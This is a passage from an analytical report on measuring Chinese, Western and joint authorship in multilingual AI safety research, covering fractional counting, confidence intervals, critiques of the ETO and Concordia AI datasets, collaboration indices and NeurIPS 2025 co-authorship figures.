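Under whole counting, China, Singapore and Australia each get one credit for *MPO*. Fractional counting by author gives China 6/11 (55%), Singapore 4/11 (36%) and Australia 1/11 (9%). A simpler version divides the credit equally among the countries, so each gets a third. Monash's one author then counts as much as Harbin's six, so dividing by author seems better when the number of authors at each institution is known.

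When an author has several affiliations, each can receive a very small fraction of a paper's credit. For the Chinese dataset paper, Baldwin receives 1/9 of the credit, and a third of that goes to Melbourne. The West therefore receives 1/27 of the credit, or about 4%, although the paper is classed as fully China–West.

### Ten papers worked through

The ten papers in this example include all those discussed so far except the English *Do-Not-Answer*. Two more have no affiliation in either China or the West. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) studied Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. Whether a study of Singlish and standard English covers two languages is debatable, but the paper is included as an example from a single third country. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily models agree with a user's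 beliefs in 38 languages, including Chinese. Its authors work in India and Thailand.

The papers are here because they show hard cases. Their shares are not an estimate of the field's.

The table gives the number of authors who list each institution. Authors with several affiliations appear more than once. The last column counts Hong Kong as China.

| Paper | Authors | Affiliations | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
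| *All Languages Matter* | 7 | Tencent AI Lab 5, Chinese University of Hong Kong 4, Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen 1 | Chinese-only |
| Deng and colleagues | 4 | DAMO Academy, Singapore 3, Nanyang 2, Hupan Lab, Hangzhou 2, Chinese University of Hong Kong 1 | Remainder |
| Wang and colleagues | 9 | LibrAI 6, MBZUAI 5, MiraclePlus 2, Tsinghua 1, Melbourne 1 | China–West |
| Shen and colleagues | 9 | Johns Hopkins 7, Pennsylvania 1, Ohio State 1 | Western-only |
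| Zhao and colleagues | 11 | Harbin Institute of Technology 6, National University of Singapore 2, Singapore Management University 1, Singapore University of Technology and Design 1, Monash 1 | China–West |
| Lim and colleagues | 6 | GovTech Singapore 5, Singapore University of Technology and Design 1 | Remainder |
| Yong and colleagues | 5 | Cohere Labs 3, Brown 2 | Western-only |
| Yoon and colleagues | 3 | Georgia Tech 2, Korea University 1 | Remainder |
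| Al Sahili and colleagues | 3 | Queen Mary, London 3, Jožef Stefan Institute 1 | Western-only |
| Shah and colleagues | 4 | Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar 3, Asian Institute of Technology, Bangkok 1 | Remainder |

Eight of the ten papers tested models in Chinese, and only four of those eight have an author at an institution in mainland China.

Assigning two organisations on the Chinese dataset's title page to countries required guesswork. LibrAI is counted under the United Arab Emirates because three of its authors had also listed it on the English *Do-Not-Answer* paper, where they gave email addresses at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. MiraclePlus is counted under China because one of its two authors also lists Tsinghua. Neither guess affects the paper's class, since Tsinghua and Melbourne are enough to make it a China–West paper. But LibrAI accounts for 43% of the paper's fractional credit,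 so assigning it to Australia instead would raise the West's share from 4% to 46%.

The next table shows the fractional credits, with company labs placed by location where the title page gives one.

| Paper | Mainland China | Hong Kong | West | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All Languages Matter* | 0.571 | 0.429 | 0 | 0 |
| Deng and colleagues | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.222 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.741 |
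| Zhao and colleagues | 0.545 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.364 |
| Yoon and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| The three Western-only papers | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| The two papers from Asia outside China | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 1.589 | 0.554 | 3.795 | 4.063 |

The MultiJail paper is the most sensitive to the assignment rules. Assigning affiliations by location and counting Hong Kong separately gives China 25% of the paper. Assigning them by headquarters moves the DAMO Academy affiliations from Singapore to China and raises China's share to 62.5%, and also counting Hong Kong as China raises it to 75%. The paper stays in the remainder class in every case because two of its authors list Nanyang. Under the looser rule, which requires only one Chinese affiliation per author, it would be Chinese-only if both DAMO Academy and Hong Kong counted as China.

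The last table gives the shares for all ten papers under each combination of rules. When Hong Kong is treated as separate from China, it counts as elsewhere. The whole counts treat the West as one unit, so a paper with authors in both the United States and Canada gives the West one credit. Counting each Western country separately would give eight credits for six papers.

| Share of the ten papers | Hong Kong as China, labs by location | Hong Kong as China, labs by headquarters | Hong Kong apart, labs by location | Hong Kong apart, labs by headquarters |
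|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-only | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Western-only | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| China–West | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Remainder | 40% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| China, whole | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| West, whole | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Elsewhere, whole | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| China, fractional | 21% | 25% | 16% | 20% |
| West, fractional | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Elsewhere, fractional | 41% | 37% | 46% | 42% |

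China's share is 40% by whole counting and between 16% and 25% by fractional counting, so the counting method affects the result more than the other two rules do. Authors at Chinese institutions worked on four of the papers, but shared credit with authors in other countries on three and with authors in Hong Kong on the fourth. A figure for China's share that doesn't name the counting method could be off by a factor of two.

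The joint share could be anywhere from 0% to 40% based on the whole counts alone. Fractional totals don't determine the share either, and they can make cooperation almost invisible. The two China–West papers supply only 0.13 of the West's 3.79 credits.

The joint share is 20% in all four columns, but it could easily change because each of the two China–West papers has only one Western author. The share would fall to 10% if the Monash author were in Malaysia or if only first affiliations counted, and to zero if the definition required two authors from each side.

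### How little ten papers can establish

Even with every classification beyond dispute, ten papers would say very little about a whole literature. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly how far chance could have moved the result in a random sample. The textbook formula works badly for small samples. For two papers out of ten it gives a range from −5% to 45%, and a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this:

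( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *n* is the number of papers, *p* is the observed share and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *n* = 10 and *p* = 0.2, the interval runs from 5.7% to 51.0%. If two of ten randomly chosen papers were joint, cooperation in the field could be rare, or half the papers could be joint. These ten papers were not chosen at random, so the interval doesn't apply to the field. It only shows how much uncertainty would remain if they had been.

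A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. The corpus collected by Yong and colleagues has about 20 papers that study Chinese. If four of them were joint, the share would again be 20%, and the interval would be 8% to 42% if we treat the papers as a random sample. With 40 joint papers out of 200, the interval would be 15% to 26%.

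## What CSET and Concordia AI have counted

Nobody has applied this procedure to a large set of multilingual safety papers. The nearest published figures come from broader counts by CSET's observatory, ETO, and by Concordia AI. These results depend heavily on how each organisation chose its papers. In ETO's count, for example, the American share fell from 40% to 21% over three editions, and changes in the data probably explain much of the drop.

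### How ETO finds papers

ETO starts from its Merged Academic Corpus, a database of hundreds of millions of articles. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, its staff trained a machine-learning model on labeled examples to pick out the articles on AI safety. ETO defines the topic very broadly, to include "AI safety, security, and related concerns". It warns that the model sometimes produces false positives and asks readers to treat the figures as estimates.

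Even a low error rate matters because ETO puts safety research at only about 2% of all AI research. If the classifier wrongly accepted one in every 200 other AI papers, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the papers it labels as safety research. They would also tend to raise China's share, because ETO finds that China, compared with the United States, is less prominent in safety research than in AI research as a whole.

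The definition is broad. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* names data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection (recognising input unlike the training data) among the notable clusters. Many papers on these subjects do not concern language models. Bosch, the German maker of car parts and appliances, ranks eighth among companies in ETO's current table with 93 papers, ahead of Nvidia and Baidu. Some of the research is therefore presumably about cars and industrial machines.

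The current table describes the papers as English-language, but the earlier posts suggest a slightly looser rule. They refer to English titles and abstracts and exclude articles published only in Chinese. Many Chinese journals print an English abstract above a Chinese article, so the count may include some articles whose main text is in Chinese. It probably still misses much of what researchers in China write for domestic readers.

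ETO uses whole counting, so the American and Chinese totals both include the papers that the two countries wrote together.

### The figures for 2019 to 2024

The table below lists the seven countries with the most papers. Growth compares 2024 with 2019. Top-cited papers are the most-cited 10% from each publication year, according to the definition in ETO's earlier posts.

| Country | Papers | Share | Growth | Top-cited papers | Share of top-cited |
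|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 209 | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 230 | 4% |

Chinese papers are about as likely as American ones to be highly cited. The top-cited group includes 13.9% of the American papers and 13.5% of the Chinese ones, so the gap between 30% and 16% is mainly because Americans publish more. The difference in average citations is larger, at 48.1 per American paper and 35.5 per Chinese paper, but more of the Chinese papers are recent and have had less time to collect citations. Comparing papers within each year avoids this problem.

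If output grew steadily, the growth rates suggest that the United States published roughly 1,500 papers in 2019 and 2,500 in 2024, while China went from a little over 400 to around 2,000. The ratio of American to Chinese papers would have fallen from more than 3:1 to about 5:4.

Individual institutions show a similar shift. Tsinghua was fifth in ETO's ranking for 2018–2023 and is now second with 588 papers, behind Carnegie Mellon with 646. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is third with 494. Tsinghua also leads the ranking for top-cited papers, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126.

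The table doesn't give the West's combined share. The top ten also includes France and Italy, and the shares of its seven Western countries add up to about 39% of all papers, but this sum counts a paper with American and German authors twice. The seven countries' true combined share could be anywhere from 21%, if every paper from the other six also had an American author, to 39%, if no paper had authors from more than one of the seven.

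ETO notes that some articles lack information about where their authors work, and its figures suggest that there are many of them. The counts and percentages imply a total of about 56,000 papers. The ten leading countries account for only 57% of that, although whole counting normally produces shares that add up to more than 100%. To fill the gap, about 26 more countries would each need nearly as many papers as Japan, which is tenth with 931. Even if all the remaining countries together had half as many credits as the top ten, around 8,000 papers, or one in seven, would have no country. The American share of the papers with a known country would then be about 25%, and the Chinese share about 14%.

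### Why the American share fell

ETO has published these figures for three overlapping periods.

| Years | All papers | US share | China share | US share of top-cited | China share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The reported American share almost halved when the period moved forward by two years. Consecutive editions have five of their six years in common, so each drop must come from replacing one old year with one new year, unless the older records also changed.

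The American share fell from 40% (about 12,000 of 30,000 papers) to 30% (about 13,500 of 45,000). Replacing 2017 with 2023 would therefore have added a net 15,000 papers, but a net of only 1,500 with an American author. If the older records had not changed, the American share in 2023 would have had to be roughly 15%, after averaging 40% over the previous six years. Authorship is very unlikely to change that much in a year.

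The drop from 30% to 21% is even harder to explain this way, because the number of American papers fell from about 13,500 to 11,829. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have increased it, since American output grew. Either ETO removed American papers from the count or lost the information that they were American, or the earlier percentages covered only papers with a known country, in which case 13,500 is too high. But both posts present those percentages as shares of all the safety articles.

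The steady-growth reconstruction implies that the current data contain about 10,700 American papers for 2018–2023, a fifth fewer than the edition covering those years. It implies about 5,000 Chinese papers instead of 5,400, a drop of less than a tenth. If the total for those years is still 45,000, the American share would now be 24%. Revised data would then account for about six points of the nine-point fall, and the change of years for three.

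The ratio of American to Chinese papers fell from 3.3 to 2.5 and then to 1.7, but it would have stayed the same if papers had lost their affiliations equally in all countries. For missing affiliations alone to cut the American share from 40% to 21%, almost half the papers that used to have a country would have to lose it. That would also have cut China's share to about 6%, but it stayed at 12%. Missing affiliations could still explain much of the American fall if Chinese output grew fast enough to cancel their effect on China's share, which is plausible given the growth rates in the current table.

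Some evidence suggests that more affiliations went missing. The American, Chinese and European shares totalled 71% in the edition covering 2017–2022 and 60% in the edition covering 2018–2023. The rest of the world would have had to gain about 11 points to make up the difference, but India, the fastest-growing country in the current top ten, still has only 4%.

Retraining the classifier could reduce the number of American papers if it then accepted some new topics and rejected some old ones. A looser classifier would lower the American share relative to China's by letting in more ordinary AI papers, but accepting more papers can't reduce the number of American ones. Both posts also put safety research at about 2% of AI research, which gives no sign of a looser standard.

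Adding journals from other countries to the database would lower the American share but not the American count. Removing a source, or merging duplicate versions of papers, could lower both. ETO spent several months improving and updating its data, according to the post on 2017–2022. The post on 2018–2023 says that American authors lost "a couple percentage points relative to European authors" among the top-cited papers, but the published figures show their lead over Europe falling from 43 points to 27. ETO may have been comparing the new figures with a recalculated version of the old ones.

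The published tables don't show how much each of these causes contributed, so reading the three editions as a trend is unwise. The growth rates within the current table are better evidence, because the same data release covers all six years. They also show China gaining on the United States, though the proportion of missing affiliations could still vary from year to year.

### How Concordia AI selects papers and groups

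For *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI collected papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 with "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". The papers had to study frontier models, mainly large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research. The report counts GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier models, but not GPT-3. Concordia AI acknowledges that this restriction excludes many relevant papers on smaller models, but accepts that to keep the set clearly defined. For example, a study of bias in a large Chinese chatbot could qualify, while a paper on training a small model to detect Chinese insults probably could not.

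The report also leaves out AI security, such as protecting a model's data or the computers it runs on, but it includes research on attacks that make a model misbehave. ETO's definition includes security.

Concordia AI sorts the papers by research direction, such as alignment (shaping what a model tends to do), robustness and monitoring. Alignment is the most common. None of the directions concerns language, but the report describes a preprint from Tianjin University on whether developers can control a model's values across languages. It also mentions a test set from Shanghai AI Lab that covers Chinese values such as harmony.

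To identify key research groups, Concordia AI recorded each paper's last two or three authors, whom it calls anchor authors, because senior researchers who guided a project are often listed last. A group qualified if at least one member was an anchor author on at least three of the papers. Eleven groups qualified in May 2024, compared with 13 on an October 2023 list that used a lower threshold. Concordia AI removed five groups from the earlier list, merged two at Tsinghua and added four.

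This method works less well for papers with authors in several countries. Timothy Baldwin, the last author of the Chinese version of *Do-Not-Answer*, would be an anchor author even though he lists no institution in China. A Chinese group could supply a paper's first author and do most of the work, but the paper wouldn't count towards the group's three if the last authors all worked abroad.

### From six papers a month to more than fifty

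The table below combines figures from the May 2024 report, Concordia AI's review of 2024 and a podcast from 2026.

| Period | Papers a month |
|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 |
| Six months before May 2024 | nearly 15 |
| 2023, from April | about 7 |
| 2024, to mid-December | about 18 |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 |

The overlapping figures for 2023 and 2024 are consistent. Together they imply about ten papers a month in late 2023 and 17 a month in early 2024. The rate therefore rose most steeply around the turn of the year, then changed little for the rest of 2024. Concordia AI suggested that interest might have levelled off.

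Concordia AI's review also reports that the number of key groups rose from 11 in May 2024 to 24 in December. It suggests that more researchers may be making frontier safety their main focus, because the number of groups grew while the monthly number of papers held steady. But the database also roughly doubled, from about 130 papers to 270. If the three papers that qualify a group as key can date from any point since April 2023, more groups will qualify as time passes, even if nobody publishes faster. The increase is therefore weak evidence of a change in focus.

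The show notes for The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* list a 2025 edition of the report, and Concordia AI released the 2026 edition on July 14. Nathan Labenz, the host, gives the figure of 50 to 60 papers a month in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, where he describes what he saw on the companion website. He says the count started at a couple of papers a month in 2023 and has risen more than tenfold. Concordia AI's own average for 2023 was seven a month, which would make the rise seven- to ninefold.

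That increase is still large, and it suggests that any levelling off in 2024 was temporary. But part of it may come from how Concordia AI defines which papers count. In 2023, a paper had to study one of the strongest models available to qualify. By 2026, almost any study of a current chatbot involves a model stronger than GPT-3.5, so if Concordia AI has kept the same threshold, a much larger share of the literature now qualifies.

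Labenz also compares the Chinese figure with an estimate of 50 to a few hundred papers a month from the United States or the English-speaking world. He got that estimate from AI chatbots, so it shouldn't be used as the Western figure in a comparison.

### Which papers count as Chinese

Microsoft Research Asia and ByteDance's Responsible AI team are both among the 11 key groups of May 2024. Microsoft is an American company, and its lab counts as Chinese because of where it is. ByteDance is a Chinese company, but *The State of AI Safety in China* leaves its team off a chart of the groups' locations because researchers in the United States did the relevant safety work. Neither location nor company headquarters alone would put both on the list. Concordia AI's review counts two private company labs among the 11 groups, which must be these two, so every company lab on the list was a borderline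 case.

This affects co-authorship counts made from the database. A paper written entirely by ByteDance staff in the United States is Western-only by location, although it appears in a collection of Chinese papers. A preprint on the misuse of AI in chemistry, by Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China, counts as China–West co-authorship only if the lab is classified by its headquarters rather than its location.

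Apparently, a "substantial contribution" can also come from one person. The report's notable papers include one by an international team on the risks of AI agents in science, and the only Chinese participant the report mentions is a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Concordia AI's review of 2024 describes the database as covering papers by Chinese institutions, which suggests affiliation matters more than nationality.

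Concordia AI seems to count Hong Kong as part of China. The selection of papers by Chinese researchers in its *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) includes one from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and another from the City University of Hong Kong, the Harbin Institute of Technology and Microsoft. Concordia AI doesn't specify which Microsoft office was involved, so the second paper could be a China–West paper or, by location, a purely Chinese one.

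Concordia AI's review of 2024 names three papers, all on AI in science, as strong examples of international collaboration, but gives no overall figure for foreign co-authors. The database gained 18 papers a month that year, more than 200 in total, and three examples cannot show how many of the others were joint. Because the database lists papers individually, someone could work out the share by checking each paper's affiliations.

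### Why the two counts cannot be combined

| | ETO | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI safety, security and related concerns | Safety of large models and AI for science |
| Selection | Trained classifier | By hand |
| Countries | All | Only papers with a substantial Chinese contribution |
| Period | 2019–2024 | From April 2023 |
| Chinese papers in 2024 | Around 2,000 (estimated from growth) | About 210 |

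ETO's figure is nearly ten times Concordia AI's for the same year and country. Most of the difference presumably comes from ETO's broader definition, along with some false positives.

Concordia AI's count of Chinese frontier safety papers is not directly comparable with ETO's count of American papers, because ETO uses a broader category. ETO's data alone give an American lead of about five to four for 2024. Comparing Concordia AI's figure of about 210 Chinese papers with ETO's figure of about 2,500 American ones would increase that lead to 12 to one, but only because the categories differ.

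The two counts also differ in which institutions are prominent. Shanghai AI Lab accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, but it is not among ETO's top ten organisations by number of papers. A study of frontier models that relied on ETO's ranking could easily miss the lab.

Concordia AI's database also contains no papers written by Western institutions alone, apart from any that qualify through a Chinese company's foreign staff. It could therefore show what share of Chinese papers have Western co-authors, but not what share of the whole field's papers are joint. Suppose 40 of 200 papers in such a database were joint, or 20%. If Western researchers had written another 600 papers without Chinese partners, the joint share of all 800 papers would be 5%.

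The two sources could still be combined by looking up each of Concordia AI's papers in ETO's data and counting how many the classifier found and how many of those lack affiliation data. These counts would give the classifier's recall on Chinese research on advanced models and a direct estimate of how much missing affiliations lower China's share.

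## Estimating the share written by Chinese and Western authors together

No published count gives the share of China–West papers in multilingual safety research. For AI safety as a whole, the nearest result is a chart by Bucknall and colleagues of how often American researchers wrote safety papers with partners in several other countries. China overtook the United Kingdom as the most frequent partner in 2017 and stayed ahead in the later years shown, but the chart leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The chart does not cover papers that researchers in China wrote with Europeans, Canadians or Australians but no Americans.

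According to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO)'s *Documentation*, the downloadable dataset Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics gives yearly counts of joint papers for each pair of countries, with separate figures for AI safety, natural language processing and large language models. Dividing the US–China figure for AI safety by the total number of safety papers will give a better number than the estimates below. ETO's online Country Activity Tracker uses the same data and was last updated on December 11, 2025, according to its *CAT* page.

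Some papers belong to several pairs, so the pair counts give only a range for the China–West total, from the largest single pair count to the sum of all the counts.

A count closer to the subject would need labels for individual papers. CSET has published some in *CSET scholarly literature metadata over OpenAlex works*, which covers papers in OpenAlex, a free database of scientific publications. For English-language papers published after 2009, the file records whether one classifier assigned them to natural language processing and, for AI papers, whether another labeled them as safety research. Someone could select the papers with both labels, add the affiliations from OpenAlex and sort the papers into the four classes. The result would cover safety research on language technology, but not specifically research on Chinese, because the file's language labels describe the title and abstract,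 not the language studied.

### What the national totals allow

ETO's totals for 2019 to 2024 include about 56,300 safety papers, of which 11,829 have an American author and 6,772 have a Chinese one. The two figures add up to much less than the total, so there may be no overlap, but every paper with a Chinese author could also have an American one. The number of joint papers is therefore between 0 and 6,772, or 0% to 12% of the total.

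The chart by Bucknall and colleagues narrows the estimate only slightly. If fewer than half of the American papers have a foreign co-author, then fewer than 5,915 have a Chinese one, and the ceiling falls to 10.5%.

One tempting shortcut is to assume independence, meaning that an American author is as likely to appear on a Chinese paper as on any other. The expected number of joint papers is then

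*n*(US) × *n*(China) / *N* = 11,829 × 6,772 / 56,300 ≈ 1,420,

or 2.5% of the total. Even this depends on the denominator. If about 8,000 of the papers have no recorded country, as the previous section estimated, leaving them out raises the result to about 1,660 papers, or 3.4% of the rest.

Independence is a poor baseline because people mostly write with colleagues nearby. If each paper in a field had authors from only one country, there would be no joint papers, but the formula would still predict 1,420 of them from the same totals. A real count below 1,420 would therefore not be evidence that politics keeps researchers apart. It might only mean that safety researchers, like most others, usually work with people nearby.

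*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* uses a better baseline, which starts from international papers only. For each year, the researchers generated random networks that preserve, on average, how many partner countries each country has and how many international collaborations it takes part in. They then compared the real number of joint papers for each pair with the number in the random networks:

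*z* = (observed − expected) / standard deviation.

A link counts as significant here if *z* is above 2. The link between the United States and China was not significant in 2017–2021. The two countries wrote fewer AI papers together than the model predicts, and the gap became more significant between 2000 and 2021 even though the number of joint papers rose.

A *z*-score can move away from zero simply because a field grows. If a pair of countries always publishes 10% fewer joint papers than expected, the shortfall looks like noise among 100 papers but is clear among 10,000. The divergence was stronger when the researchers repeated the analysis with a correction for the model's variance, so growth probably doesn't fully explain it. For multilingual safety, the study of all AI research up to 2021 mainly gives a reason to expect fewer joint papers than the two countries' many foreign partnerships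 would suggest.

Research on AI bias is closer to the subject, and its totals give a much tighter upper limit. Shrestha and colleagues found 389 papers with an American author and 60 with a Chinese author. They report that 337 papers, or 48.7%, had an American first author, so the corpus has about 690 papers. At most 60 of these, or 8.7%, can therefore have both Chinese and Western authors.

Authors in China led 51 of the 60 papers, so the other nine presumably had a first author abroad. Roughly nine to 60 papers therefore had authors both in China and elsewhere, though the foreign partners may not have been Western. Only 15% of the Chinese papers had a first author abroad, compared with 41% of the British and 35% of the German ones. If multilingual safety resembles bias research, Chinese groups mostly lead the work they take part in, and foreign teams seldom add a Chinese partner.

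### Salton's index

The raw number of joint papers tends to be high for large countries and low for small ones. Salton's index corrects for this by dividing the number of joint papers by the geometric mean of the two national totals:

*S* = *n*(joint) / √( *n*(US) × *n*(China) ).

The index is 0 when the two countries share no papers and 1 when they share all of them. For ETO's safety totals, the square root is about 8,950, so the 1,420 papers expected under independence would give an index of 0.16. The maximum for this pair is 0.76, because the United States has more papers than China and cannot share them all. Pairs of very unequal size have a lower maximum, so their values are hard to compare with those of equal pairs.

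AI research as a whole supplies a worked case. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research*, about 1.2 million AI articles appeared between 2017 and 2022. Americans contributed to 18% of them and Chinese researchers to 25%, which makes roughly 216,000 and 300,000 papers. For the number of joint papers, The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) uses ETO data to give a total of more than 46,000 over a decade. Suppose, generously, that all of these fell in the six years from 2017 to 2022. The index is then

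46,000 / √(216,000 × 300,000) ≈ 0.18,

and the joint share is 3.8%, compared with 4.5% under independence.

A count from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) gives a similar result. It reports 9,660 US–China AI papers for 2021. If AI research grew steadily, ETO's total for all AI papers implies about 245,000 that year, so the joint share would be about 4%. The two sources don't fully match, because Stanford's figures for 2020 and 2021 alone come to nearly 20,000 joint papers, more than two fifths of ETO's ten-year total for such papers. A reasonable but imprecise estimate of the joint share for all AI around 2021 is 3% to 4%.

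Applying that to safety research gives two estimates. An index of 0.18 would mean about 1,620 US–China safety papers, or 2.9%. If the number of US–China safety papers instead fell short of the number expected under independence by the same proportion as in AI research generally, there would be about 1,210, or 2.1%. Both estimates assume that safety researchers choose foreign partners much as other AI researchers do, which nobody has shown. Still, a US–China share of 8% in ETO's data would mean that safety research is unusually collaborative.

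### NeurIPS 2025

The most recent direct count covers one conference, NeurIPS 2025, where the magazine WIRED found 141 papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions. According to KrASIA, the organisers accepted 5,290 papers, so the joint share is 2.7%.

If American and Chinese authorship were independent, and each country had authors on about 16% of the papers, there would be 141 joint papers. Both countries almost certainly had authors on more than 16%, since Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), who analysed the affiliations on every accepted paper, say that American and Chinese institutions account for a substantial portion of authorships. The conference therefore had fewer joint papers than would be expected if authorship were independent, as is also true of AI research in general.

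Salton's index requires each country's total number of papers. If each total were 2,000, for example, the index would be 141/2,000, or 0.07. That is well below the 0.18 for all AI, but the 2,000 is hypothetical, and the 0.18 covers an earlier period and relies on a generous assumption.

The 2.7% is a minimum for China–West papers at the conference, because it leaves out Chinese papers with European, Canadian or Australian partners but no American ones. The rules for counting Hong Kong and company labs could also change the figure. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, define China as the mainland alone, and one of their groups contains only papers with authors from both China and the United States and no other country. A paper from Tsinghua, Stanford and Nanyang would fall outside that group, although ETO would count it for the US–China pair.

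For multilingual safety, the NeurIPS figure is useful mainly because it is recent. Few of the 5,290 papers can be about harmful output in several languages, and much of the research on that topic appears at language-processing conferences. Min and colleagues also note that US–China papers are cited more than papers by either country alone. The share of joint work may therefore be higher at a selective conference than in less prestigious venues.

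### Falling share or falling number

Commentators often say that US–China collaboration is declining without specifying whether they mean the number of joint papers or their share of all papers. The number can rise while the share falls if the rest of the literature grows faster. AI research grew by 121% between 2017 and 2022, so if joint papers had grown by 50%, their share would have dropped by about a third.

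The trend in the joint share also depends on which country's output is the denominator. According to ETO, American safety output rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, and Chinese output rose by 365%. If the number of joint safety papers had doubled over those years, their share of American papers would have risen by 20% and their share of Chinese papers would have fallen by 57%. Analysts could describe the same change as growing American dependence on China or growing Chinese independence from America. Salton's index would have fallen by 28%. To keep it level, joint papers would have had to grow to 2.8 times their 2019 number.

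Chinese research without American co-authors probably accounts for most of the change in the denominator. Hung (2025), using fractional counting and OpenAlex data, finds that the combined share of the United States and the EU fell from over 57% of AI publications in 2000 to under 25% in 2025, while China's share rose dramatically. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* uses whole counting and shows China on about twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2025. ETO's percentages for 2017–2022, which come from a different database, give a ratio of only 1.4. At a ratio of two, at least half of the Chinese papers would have no American co-author, even if every American paper had a Chinese one.

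Chinese researchers' position on the byline has also changed. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that 40% of the 40,000 articles published in 2025 by the Association for Computing Machinery, a large computer-science publisher, had corresponding authors based in China, double the figure for 2020. The corresponding author handles questions about a paper and is often a senior member of the team, so Chinese groups seem to be leading more of the work.

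Datasets disagree on whether the number of joint US–China AI papers is still rising. Stanford HAI found five times as many in 2021 as in 2010, and more than for any other pair of countries. The United States and the United Kingdom came second with 3,560. But Biometric Update's *China, US still lead the world on AI cooperation despite recent drop* reports that the US–China count fell from over 10,000 to 9,660 in the latest year of that series, a drop of at least 3%. The Emerging Technology Observatory found a rise of about 3% for the same year. These changes are too small, and too dependent on the dataset, to show a turning point.

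US–China co-authorship also seems to have held up better in AI than in other sciences, at least at first. ETO cites Japanese government analysts who found that US–China papers in all fields fell by 5% in 2021, the first drop in 28 years, while international papers overall rose by 7%. The date of that first drop is uncertain, since Axios' *The global web of science collaboration is expanding* (2023) puts the start of the decline in 2020.

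### Since 2023

The 141 papers at NeurIPS 2025 support the view that the collaboration persists. Researchers in the two countries were still finishing projects together and getting them into one of the field's most competitive conferences. The National goes further and says that research partnerships "continue to thrive". Its total of 46,000 papers is weak support for that claim, because it covers ten years and would still be large if joint work had stopped entirely in 2024.

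Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that US–China collaboration in AI peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China. She also says the joint share has been declining in recent years. Dagens' *China boycotts US AI conference* cites research by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that dates a decline in collaboration on several key technologies to the same year. If Zhang is right, joint work had started to shrink well before the current generation of language models, and ETO's 3% rise in 2021 was at most a pause in the decline.

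Researchers give several reasons why collaboration would have kept shrinking. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who was a communications chair for NeurIPS 2025, told The Wire China that he sees "very few, if any" collaborations between China and the United States and that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at an American public university said he now gets hardly any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Others mentioned visa restrictions and the China Initiative, an American counter-espionage programme that ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. These accounts offer reasons collaboration could decline, but they don't measure the decline. Ren's "if any" is clearly too strong, since NeurIPS had 141 joint papers.

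A comparison of two figures also suggests that joint authorship has become less common. The joint share was roughly 3% to 4% for all AI research around 2021 and 2.7% at NeurIPS in 2025, even though a selective conference might be expected to have a higher share than average. This is only weak evidence, because the difference is small and the first figure covers journals and conferences of every kind while the second covers a single conference.

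The share has very likely fallen since its peak because Chinese output has grown so fast. It is much less clear whether the number of jointly written papers has fallen since 2023. The Country Activity Tracker should eventually answer this for the US–China pair, but its data for recent years are incomplete, and an analyst who ignored the warning flag on those years would see a decline even if there were none.

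### Changes that could pass for a change in collaboration

On March 23, 2026, the NeurIPS organisers published a handbook that appeared to bar anyone on a broad list of US-sanctioned entities, along with their collaborators. The list includes dozens of Chinese organisations. The organisers reversed the rule four days later and apologised, but the China Association for Science and Technology still refuses to count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when it assesses scientists' work. The Wire China reports that the China Computer Federation was among the bodies that called for a boycott, while Dagens reports that the federation accepted the organisers' explanation and did not join one. The federation may have changed its position after the reversal.

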